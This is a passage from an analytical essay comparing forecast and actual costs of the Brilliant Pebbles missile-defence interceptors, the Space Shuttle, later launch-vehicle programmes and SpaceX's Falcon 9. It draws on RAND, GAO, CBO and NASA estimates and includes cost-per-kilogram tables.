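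The two $11 billion estimates are also hard to reconcile. Henry Cooper, who ran SDIO from July 1990, recalled that the sum covered a constellation of 1,000 interceptors, each replaced once over two decades. A slide that Wood showed at a Washington event, reproduced in *Brilliant Pebbles Returns* (2005), gave the same sum for a deployed constellation of 2,000. Wood may have been counting replacements, though the slide does not indicate this. Cooper's estimate is also in 1991 dollars, while Wood's is in 1989 dollars.

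### Cheaper than the next missile?

The Reagan administration required more than a low interceptor price. In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, Paul Nitze, the president's adviser on arms control, set two conditions for deployment. The defence had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and it had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that expanding it had to cost less than the extra missiles needed to offset the expansion. Otherwise the Soviet Union could defeat the defence by spending less on extra missiles than the United States spent on expanding it. Donohue recalls that similar reasoning in the 1960s helped persuade the United States to accept severe limits on missile defence.

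Nitze's condition requires the cost-exchange ratio, the defender's extra spending for each extra dollar the attacker spends, to be below 1. If ten interceptors must orbit for each one within reach (an absentee ratio of 10), and the Soviet Union adds a missile costing $50 million, the United States needs ten more interceptors to cover it with a single shot. It meets Nitze's condition only if each interceptor costs less than $5 million, including launch and upkeep. With an absentee ratio of 100, the limit is $500,000.

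SDIO was slow to make this calculation. Donohue writes that when his RAND team began work in 1984, officials considered cost analysis "premature" and largely prohibited it. The team worked for the Pentagon's policy chief, Fred Iklé, and started from engineering data on each part's weight and first-unit cost, in 1985 dollars.

A rocket motor suitable for an orbiting interceptor weighed 315 kilograms and cost $171,000, or about $540 a kilogram. Martin Marietta and Ball Aerospace had estimated that a complete interceptor of 341 kilograms would cost $4.5 million. Subtracting the motor left about $102,000 a kilogram for the front end, which holds the optics, electronics and steering rockets. That was nearly 190 times the motor's cost per kilogram. Each extra kilogram of front end also required a bigger motor, a bigger carrier satellite and more launch capacity. The team put the carrier satellite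 at about $35,000 a kilogram.

The team's baseline interceptor weighed 400 kilograms, including a 30-kilogram front end, and each carrier held about 20 interceptors. The team assumed that an improved Space Shuttle would launch the system for $3,000 a kilogram, compared with roughly $5,300 for the existing Shuttle. It also assumed a production learning curve with a progress ratio of 90%. The carriers and launches were the system's largest estimated costs, and both depended largely on the weight of the front end.

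Many SDI advocates used the cost of America's MX missile as a stand-in for the cost of a Soviet missile. But the United States built only 100 MXs, so each carried a large share of the development cost, which made Soviet missiles look very expensive. RAND instead estimated the cost of Soviet missiles from their weight, using the first-unit costs of other American missiles. It added 15 years of operating costs and left out whatever the Soviet Union had already spent. It also left out research and military construction for both sides.

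The team then simulated attacks of 4,000 to more than 23,000 warheads, each launched when the orbiting interceptors were worst placed. For each size of defence, it calculated what share of the targets' value would survive. From these results it worked out how much more the United States would have to spend to preserve the same share as Soviet spending rose.

RAND's ratios of 1.5 to 5.8 covered two designs, one using only interceptors and the other combining them with orbiting lasers. The ratios were worst when the defence had to save 90% of target value. In that case, the ratio for the interceptor-only design was 5.2.

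It was generous to the defence to assume that its sensors could tell warheads from decoys perfectly and that every satellite would work for 15 years. In a sample of 78 military spacecraft, only about half had lasted five years and a tenth had lasted eight. Some assumptions worked against the defence, such as the simulation's limit of one shot at each target in each phase of flight, even when spare interceptors were available.

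The team changed its assumptions one at a time to see what would bring the ratio below 1. A much larger rocket, launching at $800 a kilogram, lowered the ratio by 25% at the most demanding level, to about 3.9. If the cost of the defence falls linearly with the launch price, even free launch would have left the ratio at about 3.4. A flatter learning curve, with a progress ratio of 95%, raised the cost ratio by roughly half, to nearly 8. Donohue adds that the Pentagon had rarely achieved even the 90% curve on systems this complex.

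Only a much lighter interceptor passed Nitze's test. If engineers could shrink the front end from 30 kilograms to 2, the whole interceptor would weigh 30 kilograms and the ratio would fall below 1. RAND reached this result before Wood made his estimates. Donohue thinks the result may have encouraged SDIO to pursue what became Brilliant Pebbles, though SDIO's supporters had complained that RAND was biased against them. He concedes that his team may have become more hostile to SDI than it realised, partly in reaction to the "wild claims" of SDI's advocates.

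The result depended on hardware that did not exist. Manufacturers had forecast lighter rockets, but none would comment on building a self-steering front end that weighed less than five kilograms. Donohue also warns that adding research and construction costs might push even the light interceptor back above 1.

RAND estimated that the first such interceptor would cost $16,000 a kilogram, or about $480,000. That is close to the Pentagon's later figure of $500,000 and nearly five times Wood's figure of $100,000. On a 90% learning curve, the cost would fall to $100,000 only at about the 30,000th interceptor, and later still after adjusting for inflation between 1985 and 1988. Wood thought a constellation of 7,000 was reasonable. His price was therefore achievable only with a cheaper first unit, a steeper learning curve or a far larger order.

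Speed was a further difficulty. RAND's interceptors had to reach 6 kilometres a second to catch missiles in the boost phase, and most studies of Brilliant Pebbles assumed the same. According to FPRI, the technology available in 1987 would have given about 1 kilometre a second, and SDIO's 1992 test vehicle was meant to reach 2. That vehicle weighed 30 kilograms, similar to RAND's light interceptor, but it would have had to be much heavier to go fast enough. RAND found that, for a given payload, weight rises with speed to the power of 2.2, so tripling the vehicle's speed would raise its weight to about 340 kilograms, not far below the baseline that had failed the test. The comparison is rough, since engineers do not always make a test vehicle as light as they can, but it suggests that SDIO was still some way from building an interceptor that was both light and fast enough.

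A slower interceptor also covers less ground, as does one with less time to reach its target. The physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued in 1990 that the pebbles would be cost-effective at the margin, assuming 600 seconds between the launch of a Soviet SS-18 missile and the release of its last warhead. FPRI calculates that the SS-18's motors burned for only 245 to 264 seconds, and puts the useful limit at less than 360 seconds. For a compact launch area, the number of interceptors needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance each can cover. Cutting the time from 600 seconds to 360 would therefore nearly triple the size of the constellation and the cost of countering each additional missile, even if every pebble cost only what was promised.

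### The reviews of 1989

Monahan commissioned a series of reviews in 1989 before committing SDIO to the pebbles. JASON's scientists found no "showstoppers" and thought industry could probably build a pebble with current technology. But they were concerned that commercial electronics lacked protection against the effects of nuclear explosions, and that the mission might depend on components that were nearly ready but not yet on the market. Each part that SDIO had to harden or specially develop would weaken the case for consumer-electronics prices.

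The Defense Science Board, which advises the defence secretary, also found technical problems but no fundamental flaw. In a separate exercise, one team devised Soviet countermeasures and another tried to answer them. The conclusion was that the pebbles faced the same threats as other satellites and should have protection built in. These reviews supported further development, but they could not show that a factory would produce the pebbles at the forecast price.

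SDIO and the Air Force jointly reviewed the cost and concluded that Phase I would cost $55 billion with Brilliant Pebbles and $69 billion with the garages. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney repeated both figures, which he called preliminary, when he sent Congress SDIO's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990).

The $14 billion saving was substantial, but smaller than Wood's unit price would lead one to expect. At $100,000 each, 7,000 pebbles would cost $700 million, while the garages and their interceptors accounted for $17.7 billion. Replacing the garages with pebbles at that price would therefore have saved $17 billion, even without cutting any tracking satellites. Part of the difference is that Wood's figure left out development. The official estimates had to cover a complete system, where a cheap interceptor made less difference.

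The total fell again after President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme towards small or accidental attacks in January 1991. SDIO estimated that the new plan would cost $41 billion in 1988 dollars. Conahan (1991) told Congress in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* that GAO had not reviewed this figure and that early estimates had traditionally risen as systems developed. The top estimate for the defence had fallen by more than $100 billion since June 1987, but SDIO had changed the mission, the quantities, the design and the method of estimating, so the fall is very weak evidence of whether interceptors were becoming cheaper to make.

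SDIO also left some of the cost of replacing equipment out of its longer plans, according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative*. This was a serious omission for a defence made of satellites that wear out. SDIO expected to spend about $90 billion, in 1991 dollars, between 1991 and 2005, with more going to Brilliant Pebbles than to any other project.

### Flight tests and cancellation

In the first flight test, on 25 August 1990, a rocket carried a pebble's sensors, processor and steering system into space to observe the rocket's own upper stage burning. An explosive bolt fired too early, the protective cover tore away the radio equipment, and controllers lost the data after 81 seconds. SDIO decided to repeat the test's aims on the second flight. On the third flight, on 22 October 1992, a 30-kilogram vehicle was supposed to chase a target and pass within ten metres of it. The booster began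 to break up after 17 seconds, and safety officers destroyed it at 55 seconds.

Both failures came from the launch equipment, so they do not count against the pebble's design, but they left SDIO with less evidence than it had planned for. GAO's *Brilliant Pebbles* (1992) reports that SDIO estimated how well a full constellation would perform using computer simulations, the only method available at that stage. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1991) had criticised a plan to pay contractors to improve the design before Livermore had fully demonstrated that it worked.

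The decisive opposition came from Congress. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited space-based defences, and in late 1991 Congress told the Pentagon to build a ground-based system that complied with the treaty. Congress promised "robust funding" for research on Brilliant Pebbles but excluded them from the initial defence. In April 1992 Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, accused Cooper of neglecting the ground-based system while planning to spend $2.6 billion on Brilliant Pebbles. Cooper cut $2 billion from the plans for space-based interceptors, and Congress made further cuts that autumn.

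SDIO removed the pebbles from the Pentagon's acquisition process and transferred them to the Air Force at the end of 1992. The Clinton administration reduced them to a technology programme early the next year, and on 1 December 1993 its missile-defence office ordered all work on them to stop. The Department of Defense's inspector general put spending on the pebbles since October 1989 at nearly $1.1 billion, and wrote that the termination did not reflect on how well officials had managed them.

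### Clementine and the advocates' reply

Some of the hardware did reach space. In January 1992, as budget cuts threatened the pebbles, Cooper's staff planned a small probe to test the pebbles' technology on a scientific mission. The probe, Clementine, took off in January 1994 and spent 73 days photographing the Moon. Its developers compared it to "a desktop computer hooked up to some camcorders and a mobile phone". It carried 23 lightweight technologies from SDI, including cameras and sensors developed for Brilliant Pebbles, and Baucom reports that all of them worked properly. It also completed one orbit without instructions from the ground.

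Clementine is the best evidence that Wood was right about small, largely commercial components, but it is much weaker evidence about price. Engineers built only one probe, and its budget covered the design and operation of a Moon mission as well as the hardware, so it doesn't show what a mass-produced pebble would have cost. Clementine also did not have to chase an accelerating missile, or wait in orbit for years and then work at a moment's notice. After it left the Moon, a computer malfunction fired its thrusters for 11 minutes and used up its fuel. Infosino could have tolerated losing one pebble in thousands, but identical pebbles might all have had the same fault.

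Supporters of the pebbles argue that politics ended the programme before anyone could test its cost estimates. High Frontier's *Brilliant Pebbles Is Affordable!* (2019) blames the Clinton administration's ideology and says a revived system could begin deployment within five years and run for 20 years at a total cost of $20 billion or less. Baucom's history supports much of the political argument, since Nunn objected mainly to the treaty implications and SDIO's priorities.

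The $20 billion figure is less well supported. High Frontier's *Update 1989-90 Brilliant Pebbles Studies!* (2019) presents it as the programme's original expected cost in present-day dollars, so it adds no new evidence about production. According to Wood's 2005 slide, the Pentagon's independent cost analysts had validated the $11 billion estimate. This validation would make the estimate more credible than his $100,000 design target, but the analysts were reviewing assumptions about a product nobody had manufactured.

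Politics also does not explain the whole delay. Abrahamson said in early 1989 that the pebbles could be ready for initial deployment within five years, and Cooper later thought they could have begun operating in 1996 with full funding and no treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget* quotes a much slower official plan, which assumed that Congress would grant the president's whole budget request but still set the production decision for 2000 and full operation for 2006.

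## Why did the Space Shuttle and its intended successors miss their promised prices?

RAND's team and SDIO both counted on launches becoming much cheaper than they were on the Space Shuttle. But NASA had promised low costs for the Shuttle too. It had a winged orbiter that carried a crew and landed on a runway, two solid rocket boosters that ships recovered from the sea, and a large fuel tank that NASA had to replace after every flight.

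### The forecast of 1972

In October 1969, George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, said the goal was to cut the cost of reaching orbit from $1,000 a pound to between $20 and $50 (Heppenheimer 1999, *The Space Shuttle Decision*). At the target price, a flight with the payload then planned would have cost $1 million to $2.5 million.

Mueller's figures assumed a vehicle with two stages, both piloted and fully reusable. In 1971 the White House budget office proposed a limit on NASA's spending that left enough for an orbiter but not for a new piloted booster, so NASA chose a partly reusable design. *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972), a study by the consulting firm Mathematica for NASA, estimated that the fully reusable design would cost $12.8 billion to develop and equip, plus $4.6 million per flight. The partly reusable design would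 cost about $7.5 billion to develop and equip, but each flight would cost roughly twice as much.

NASA published its forecast in March 1972. GAO's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) gives the main figures, in 1971 dollars. Research and development would cost $5.15 billion, or $8.1 billion with the orbiters, launch sites and other equipment. The Shuttle would fly 581 times between 1979 and 1990, about 48 times a year, and a full load of 65,000 pounds would cost $160 a pound to launch. That works out at $10.4 million a flight, close to the $10.5 million that NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, gave Congress that year, according to Aerospace Notes' *NASA's Space Shuttle* (2016).

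GAO thought the $160 figure was not meaningful because it left out the cost of developing the Shuttle and buying the orbiters, and was based on a full load, when the average load on the planned flights was 12% of capacity. With both corrections, NASA's own estimates implied that launching the planned cargo would cost $3,500 a pound on the Shuttle, compared with $3,100 on existing rockets and $2,600 on an improved family of expendable rockets.

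### An economic case built on cheaper satellites

NASA could not justify the Shuttle by savings on rockets alone, because it was spending only about $130 million a year on them, around 3% of its budget. Robert Lindley, an engineering director at NASA headquarters, proposed counting savings on satellites as well. A large cargo bay would let engineers use heavier, standardised parts, and astronauts could repair a satellite or bring it back to Earth for refurbishment.

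Heiss and Morgenstern built these savings into their comparison. For a programme of 514 flights, their estimates in 1970 dollars come to:

| | Existing rockets | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, including development | $12.2 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Satellites and other payloads | $29.8 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Total | $42.0 billion | $34.7 billion |

The Shuttle's projected saving came entirely from payloads, not launch, and depended on the assumption that refurbishing a satellite would cost about 39% as much as building one. NASA's revised estimate of April 1973 had the same weakness, since only $0.3 billion of its $16 billion saving came from transport. Joseph McGolrick, a NASA manager who watched Lindley collect the early estimates, later called the result a "totally subjective, qualitative kind of justification". The Mathematica study was more rigorous and used satellite costs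 from Lockheed and the Aerospace Corporation, but those costs were also forecasts, because nobody had yet refurbished satellites routinely. Astronauts later repaired the Hubble telescope and a few other satellites, but refurbishment never became routine.

The study's case for the Shuttle also depended on frequent flights. Heiss and Morgenstern discounted future savings by 10% a year, as the budget office requested, and found that the Shuttle would break even at 25 to 30 flights a year. They considered this conservative, because American launches between 1964 and 1969 had been equivalent to 61 Shuttle flights a year. But many of those launches had carried short-lived satellites. Heppenheimer notes that the Corona reconnaissance satellites, which accounted for much of the Air Force's activity, were about to give way to a more capable type that would need far fewer launches.

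### The Air Force's part

The Air Force could supply many of the missing flights. Heiss and Morgenstern's 514-flight programme left out some military missions that were well suited to the Shuttle. Adding them raised the total to 624 flights and the justifiable investment from $10.2 billion to $13.9 billion. NASA therefore had a strong reason to build a Shuttle the Air Force would use.

The military's requirements were "a driving factor" in the Shuttle's design, according to GAO's *NASA Must Reconsider Operations Pricing Policy To Compensate For Cost Growth* (1982). The Air Force wanted a cargo bay 60 feet long for its reconnaissance satellites. It also wanted the orbiter to be able to return to its launch site after a single orbit, during which the Earth's rotation would carry the site well to one side of the flight path. Gliding that far sideways required large delta wings, which added weight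 and increased the area that needed protection from heat. The Air Force also needed a second launch site, at Vandenberg in California, for satellites that pass over the poles. In 1976 NASA expected 173 of 572 flights to leave from there.

In 1977 NASA also agreed to charge the Defense Department a low price, $12.2 million a flight in 1975 dollars, for six years. That was slightly less than the 1972 forecast adjusted for inflation. But NASA expected the first 44 operational flights to cost an average of $57.5 million each, and it had to cover the difference from its own budget. The forecast would have looked accurate if it had been scored only against the agreed price.

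The plan to move military satellites onto the Shuttle ended after the orbiter Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew. The Air Force returned to expendable rockets for most of its satellites, and no Shuttle ever took off from Vandenberg.

### The outcome

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. After 131 flights, Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated that NASA and Congress had spent more than $192 billion in 2010 dollars, or about $1.5 billion a launch (Pielke 2011, *Space Shuttle Costs*). Excluding the years before 1982, the average was about $1.2 billion.

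Pielke lists each year's spending in both current and 2010 dollars, and the ratio between them can be used to restate the forecasts. NASA's $10.4 million becomes $46 million in 2010 dollars. Dividing $1.5 billion by $46 million gives a score of 32, but this is unfair to NASA, because the $1.5 billion includes development and the $46 million does not. A fairer score uses the same scope on both sides:

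| Item, in 2010 dollars | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | $22.8 billion | $20.0 billion | 0.9 |
| Operating cost per flight | $46 million | $588 million | 13 |
| Cost per flight, including development and orbiters | $123 million | $1.47 billion | 12 |

GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993) gives the operating outcome, which is NASA's average for fiscal 1993, $413.5 million in that year's dollars. The forecast in the last row is NASA's estimated launch-system cost of $16.1 billion divided by 581 flights.

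Development was close to budget. The 0.9 figure is based on a NASA estimate from around the time of the first flights, and in an earlier study Pielke and Byerly found the programme as a whole "slightly over budget and severely short in capability". The Shuttle was also late. NASA's *Space Shuttle* promised an operational vehicle before 1980, but the first operational flight was in November 1982.

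A different price index would change the scores somewhat. GAO found in 1982 that the prices of the materials used up in each booster's motor had risen much more than general inflation. But either flight cost would match its forecast only if the index showed prices rising more than ten times as fast as Pielke's does between 1971 and 2010.

### Why a low flight rate is so expensive

Most of the Shuttle's costs were much the same however often it flew. NASA had to keep its launch sites open and pay engineers, technicians and flight controllers all year. The cost of each flight therefore depended on how many others shared these expenses:

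cost per flight = fixed annual cost ÷ flights per year + cost of each flight

The last term covers only the cost of what one more flight uses, such as a new tank, propellant and replacement parts. Hanushek, then deputy director of CBO, gave a Senate subcommittee figures that fit this formula exactly, with a fixed cost of $1,008 million a year and $42 million for each flight, in 1982 dollars (Hanushek 1985).

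| Flights per year | Share of fixed cost | Cost of each flight | Total per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (forecast) | $21 million | $42 million | $63 million |
| 24 | $42 million | $42 million | $84 million |
| 12 | $84 million | $42 million | $126 million |
| 4.5 (actual average) | $224 million | $42 million | $266 million |

Hanushek's own estimates covered 12, 18 and 24 flights a year, so the top and bottom rows extend his formula beyond the range he used. He was unsure how to divide costs between fixed and per-flight, and thought one more flight might cost anything from $28 million to $71 million. Later evidence supports a large fixed share. For fiscal 1993, NASA estimated that cancelling one flight would save only $44.4 million of the $413.5 million average cost per flight, so nearly nine-tenths would have remained. In 2004, after the loss of the orbiter Columbia, the Shuttle did not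 fly, but it still cost $5 billion in 2010 dollars, according to Pielke's figures.

### How much of the miss was due to refurbishment?

In 1982 dollars, NASA had promised a flight for about $23 million. By Hanushek's figures, a flight would have cost $63 million even at the planned flight rate, and it cost $266 million at the actual rate. Flying less often accounts for $203 million of the $243 million overrun, or about 83%. The other 17% comes from costs that were too high even for a full schedule. The 1993 figures give almost the same split if the fixed costs are spread over that year's seven flights.

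The two causes are closer in size when measured as ratios. Higher costs made a flight 2.8 times as expensive as promised, and the low flight rate multiplied that price by a further 4.2. If NASA had kept to its cost estimates but flown just as rarely, it would have missed its promised price by much less than $203 million.

Refurbishment is only part of the 17%. Between 1976 and 1980, the projected cost of a flight rose from $16.1 million to $27.9 million in 1975 dollars. GAO attributed 45% of that increase to the expendable tank and to supporting flights from the ground, neither of which involves refurbishment. If the rest of the overrun had a similar make-up, the direct cost of refurbishment would explain less than a tenth of the total miss.

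But refurbishment also helped to keep the flight rate low. NASA's goal was to prepare an orbiter for its next flight in two weeks, and by 1982 it already knew that many parts would wear out sooner than planned:

| Part | Planned life | Estimate by 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cell | 2,000 hours | 600–800 hours |
| Orbiter power unit | 50 missions | 10 missions |
| Main engine, between overhauls | 55 flights | 40 flights |
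| Wheels | 36 flights | 1 flight |

The projected workforce for launches at Kennedy Space Center rose by 26%, from 5,423 to 6,837. Most of the extra people were needed to prepare the vehicle for launch and refurbish it afterwards, including work on the orbiter's heat-protection tiles. This work took time as well as money, which limited how often each orbiter could fly.

In 1973, GAO questioned NASA's staffing estimates for the Shuttle. NASA expected to launch it with fewer people than the smaller, unmanned Titan IIIC rocket needed, and to maintain it with about as many as the Air Force's C-5A cargo plane needed, although the rocket and the plane each cost less than half as much to buy as the Shuttle. NASA replied that GAO might have misread the data but did not explain how.

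It is harder to say how much slow refurbishment contributed to the low flight rate, because there were other causes. Hanushek told the Senate that the market for launches was substantially smaller than expected. Tank production was also behind schedule in the early 1980s. NASA had assumed that it would lose no more than one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights, but it lost two in 135 and stopped flights for more than two years after each loss. Military and commercial customers then left.

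Weak demand alone cannot explain the shortfall, though. In 1985, before the first accident, NASA had customers waiting and still flew only nine times, the most it ever flew in a year. Forty-eight flights a year would have required each of five orbiters to fly about every five weeks. Even with enough cargo, the fleet probably could not have flown often enough to reach the promised price.

Pielke and Byerly forecast the Shuttle's cost far more accurately than NASA had, because they could work from its first eight years of costs and flights. They predicted an average of about $800 million a flight for 1991 to 2010, in 2010 dollars. The actual figure was about $1 billion, a score of 1.25. They were also lucky that two errors partly cancelled. They expected eight flights a year and annual spending of $6.2 billion, but the Shuttle averaged 4.7 flights and $4.7 billion.

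### The later promises

The government's next attempts had a variety of sponsors and technologies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, led the last two.

| Programme | Sponsor | Target | End | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Launch System, 1987 | Air Force, NASA and SDIO | $300 a pound, down from $3,000 | Congress stopped funding its successor in 1992 | Demand, then funding |
| X-30, 1986 | Pentagon and NASA | A plane that could fly from a runway to orbit | Cancelled in the early 1990s, unbuilt | Technology, then funding |
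| X-33, 1996 | NASA and Lockheed Martin | $1,000 a pound, down from about $10,000 | NASA withdrew in 2001, before any flight | Technology |
| Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle, 1995 | Air Force | 25–50% cheaper than existing rockets | In service from 2002 | Commercial demand |
| ALASA, 2011 | DARPA | 100 pounds to orbit for under $1 million | DARPA dropped the flights in 2015 | Technology |
| XS-1, 2013 | DARPA, later with Boeing | Ten flights in ten days, at under $5 million each | Boeing withdrew in 2020, before any flight | Funding |

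Five of the six never reached orbit, so they count as "deployment failed, unit price untested".

The Advanced Launch System was meant to carry very large cargoes, mainly the satellites and interceptors of SDI. Like the Shuttle, it needed many launches to repay its development cost, but after SDIO scaled back its plans and the Cold War ended, there was too little left to launch.

The X-30 and X-33 were both meant to lead to vehicles that would reach orbit in a single stage, with nothing to throw away or reassemble. Such a vehicle has to be extremely light relative to the fuel it carries. The X-30 also depended on scramjets, engines that burn fuel in air moving through them at supersonic speed, and engineers could not test them on the ground at the highest speeds required. The X-33 was a smaller test vehicle for a commercial spaceplane, VentureStar. The X-33's lightweight hydrogen tank failed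 in a ground test in 1999, and NASA decided not to fund further work on the vehicle.

ALASA was a small rocket that a fighter jet would release at high altitude. To save weight and simplify the engine, its designers mixed fuel and oxidiser in a single liquid, which exploded during ground tests. Its target price of $10,000 per pound was also modest, because DARPA mainly wanted to launch small satellites at short notice. XS-1 was a reusable booster with a small expendable upper stage. Boeing left the project without giving a detailed public explanation, so it is unclear whether the company doubted the technology or the market. Ten flights in ten days would have shown that the vehicle could fly often, but the low price also required customers for that many flights year after year.

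The Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle programme is the only one whose forecast can be checked against an outcome. It produced two reliable rockets, Lockheed Martin's Atlas V and Boeing's Delta IV. In 1998 the Air Force ordered 28 launches from the two companies for about $2 billion, or $72 million each. Both companies had invested their own money because they also expected many commercial launches, but the boom in communications satellites collapsed. The companies merged their rocket businesses in 2006, and the Air Force took over much of the fixed cost.

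By 2014 the merged company, United Launch Alliance, put its average price at about $225 million. Adjusted for consumer inflation, the 1998 price is about $105 million, so the score is a little over 2. The comparison is rough because the later average includes more launches on the largest and most expensive rockets. The technology worked, but the price still roughly doubled, largely because the fixed costs were spread over too few launches.

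## How far did SpaceX cut the cost of launch, and what does the military pay?

The optimists came closest to being right about launch. While United Launch Alliance's prices were rising, SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, was selling launches for far less. It first launched its Falcon 9 rocket in 2010 and later began landing and reusing the booster, the rocket's large first stage. In 2025 it flew Falcon rockets 165 times, more than three times the annual rate NASA had promised for the Shuttle. Most of its launches now deploy its own Starlink satellites.

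### The price of a kilogram

These prices to low orbit are in July 2026 dollars, adjusted with the consumer price index. Each assumes a full load.

| Year | Rocket | Basis, in the money of the time | Payload | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Space Shuttle | RAND's planning figure, $5,300 a kilogram | Full load | $16,000 |
| 1993 | Space Shuttle | NASA's average operating cost, $413.5 million | 29.5 tonnes, as designed | $32,000 |
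| 2004–2012 | Older US rockets | Planning figures in two official studies | – | $22,000–24,000 |
| 2010 | Falcon 9, first version | List price, $49.9–56 million | 10.4 tonnes | $7,300–8,200 |
| 2013 | Falcon 9, second version | List price, $56.5 million | 13.1 tonnes | $6,200 |
| 2016 | Falcon 9, booster recovered | List price, $62 million | 17.5 tonnes | $4,900 |
| 2026 | Falcon 9, booster recovered | List price, $74 million | 17.5 tonnes | $4,200 |

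The series mixes different kinds of figure. The 1993 Shuttle figure is what NASA spent, excluding development, while the Falcon 9 figures are prices SpaceX advertised. The CBO and National Academies studies, both of orbiting interceptors, assumed launch costs of $9,800 to $10,600 a pound, according to C4ISRNet. The conversion treats those sums as 2025 dollars. The 2026 price and the 17.5-tonne load come from FPRI. Later versions of Falcon 9 can carry that load and still recover the booster, but the 2016 rocket probably carried somewhat less.

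Even so, Falcon 9's first version cost about a third as much per kilogram as the official studies assumed, and the price has nearly halved since. RAND's team had assumed an improved Shuttle would cost $3,000 a kilogram, or about $9,300 in 2026 dollars, and Falcon 9 costs less than half of that.

A lower figure, $2,700 a kilogram, is widely cited. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, attributes the figure to NASA and applies it to the first Falcon 9. But at that rocket's capacity of 10.4 tonnes, $2,700 a kilogram implies a launch price of $28 million, about half of what SpaceX charged. The figure does match the 2016 price of $62 million divided by 23 tonnes, but that price assumed SpaceX would recover the booster, and Falcon 9 can lift 23 tonnes only if the booster is discarded.

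The usual figure for Falcon Heavy has a similar flaw. Charting the Rubicon's *spacex s1 chart pack* puts it at $1,400 a kilogram, which implies a price of $90 million for a full load of 64 tonnes. Falcon Heavy can carry that much only if it discards its three boosters, and SpaceX charges more than that for such a flight. The rocket had flown only 11 times by March 2026.

Few customers use the rocket's full capacity. In 2025, SpaceX launched 312 tonnes for customers on 43 flights, an average of about seven tonnes per flight, and earned roughly $2.6 billion from launch services, or more than $8,000 a kilogram. This figure is a better guide than the list price to what customers pay per kilogram, but it isn't a price to low orbit, because many of the satellites were going to higher orbits, which Falcon 9 can reach only with a lighter load.

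### NASA's estimate of Falcon 9

NASA's cost model had suggested that nobody could develop such a rocket so cheaply. In late 2010 its analysts entered Falcon 9's specifications into the NASA-Air Force Cost Model, which had no commercial projects in its database. They made one estimate for a traditional NASA programme and another for a more commercial one. Then they visited SpaceX, corrected some of the inputs and ran the model again. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives the results, in 2010 dollars:

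| Estimate | Assumed approach | Total | SpaceX's cost ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | Traditional NASA | $3,977 million | 0.08 |
| Before the visit | More commercial | $1,695 million | 0.18 |
| After the visit | Cost-plus contract | $1,383 million | 0.22 |
| After the visit | Fixed-price contract | $443 million | 0.68 |

The last column uses Musk's figure from *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*. He said Falcon 9 cost just over $300 million to develop from a blank sheet to its first launch four and a half years later. NASA noted that the size of SpaceX's workforce supported the company's cost claims.

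The first two estimates were about thirteen and six times too high. This is the best support for Guetlein's complaint about estimators who take an old system's cost and multiply it. The commercial estimate is more embarrassing because the analysts had already tried to allow for a leaner company.

The $443 million estimate came much closer, but the analysts made it only after seeing how SpaceX worked. They learned that Falcon 9 used more off-the-shelf hardware and more parts from the smaller Falcon 1 than they had assumed, and that they had counted some of the structure's weight as electronics, which cost much more per kilogram. For the fixed-price case, they then assumed an efficient team, lean management, stable requirements and no government oversight. An analyst who made those assumptions about every new contractor would often be badly wrong.

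About half of the $939 million gap between the two later estimates is $483 million that only NASA's cost-plus estimate includes. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the company's costs and adds a fee. The $483 million covers that fee, programme support and a reserve for problems. Most of the remaining gap comes from the assumption that the same hardware would cost half as much under a fixed price.

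### Where the savings came from

SpaceX told NASA that its development cost was low mainly because it employed fewer people, used less infrastructure, and did most of the work itself. The company estimated that each dollar it sent to an outside supplier really cost $3 to $5, because of subcontractors' overheads and profits. NASA did not analyse the difference in detail, so this is largely SpaceX's own account.

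Falcon 9's design also reduced costs. The rocket uses nine Merlin engines on its booster and a similar one on its upper stage, so the factory makes ten related engines for each new rocket instead of one or two each of several kinds. SpaceX sold launches at fixed prices and could keep whatever it saved, which gave it much more reason to cut costs than a contractor on a cost-plus contract has.

All of this came before reuse. SpaceX first landed a booster in December 2015 and was routinely reusing them by 2017. By March 2026 it had reflown a single booster 34 times. The booster separates long before the rocket reaches orbital speed, so it returns much more gently than a Shuttle orbiter did and doesn't need protection like the Shuttle's tiles. SpaceX discards the upper stage on every flight.

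The financial filing shows how reuse reduced the cost of customers' launches. SpaceX spreads the cost of building a booster over the flights it expects the booster to make, and records each flight's share as depreciation. More reuse cut this depreciation by $80 million in 2024 and by another $240 million in 2025. The 2025 cut was about $5.6 million per customer launch.

The remaining saving came from spreading fixed costs over many flights, which NASA never managed with the Shuttle. SpaceX made 165 Falcon launches in 2025, 122 of them for Starlink. The other 43 were for outside customers, fewer than the 48 a year on which NASA had based the Shuttle's price. Outside demand was still too small to fill the schedule NASA had imagined in 1972, so SpaceX created its own by starting a business that needed thousands of satellites in orbit.

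### What a launch costs SpaceX

FPRI cites a 2024 report that a Falcon 9 launch costs SpaceX as little as $15 million, or $857 per kilogram for a 17,500-kilogram payload. That is about $910 per kilogram in 2026 dollars, within the goal of $20 to $50 a pound that George Mueller set for NASA in 1969 (roughly $400 to $1,000 a kilogram today). Mueller's target was physically achievable, but reaching it took 55 years and a different kind of rocket. Customers still pay more than four times SpaceX's reported cost.

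The filing offers a check on the $15 million, though it is a loose one:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon launches | 96 | 134 | 165 |
| Launches for customers | 33 | 45 | 43 |
| Space division's cost of revenue | $1,669 million | $1,541 million | $1,352 million |
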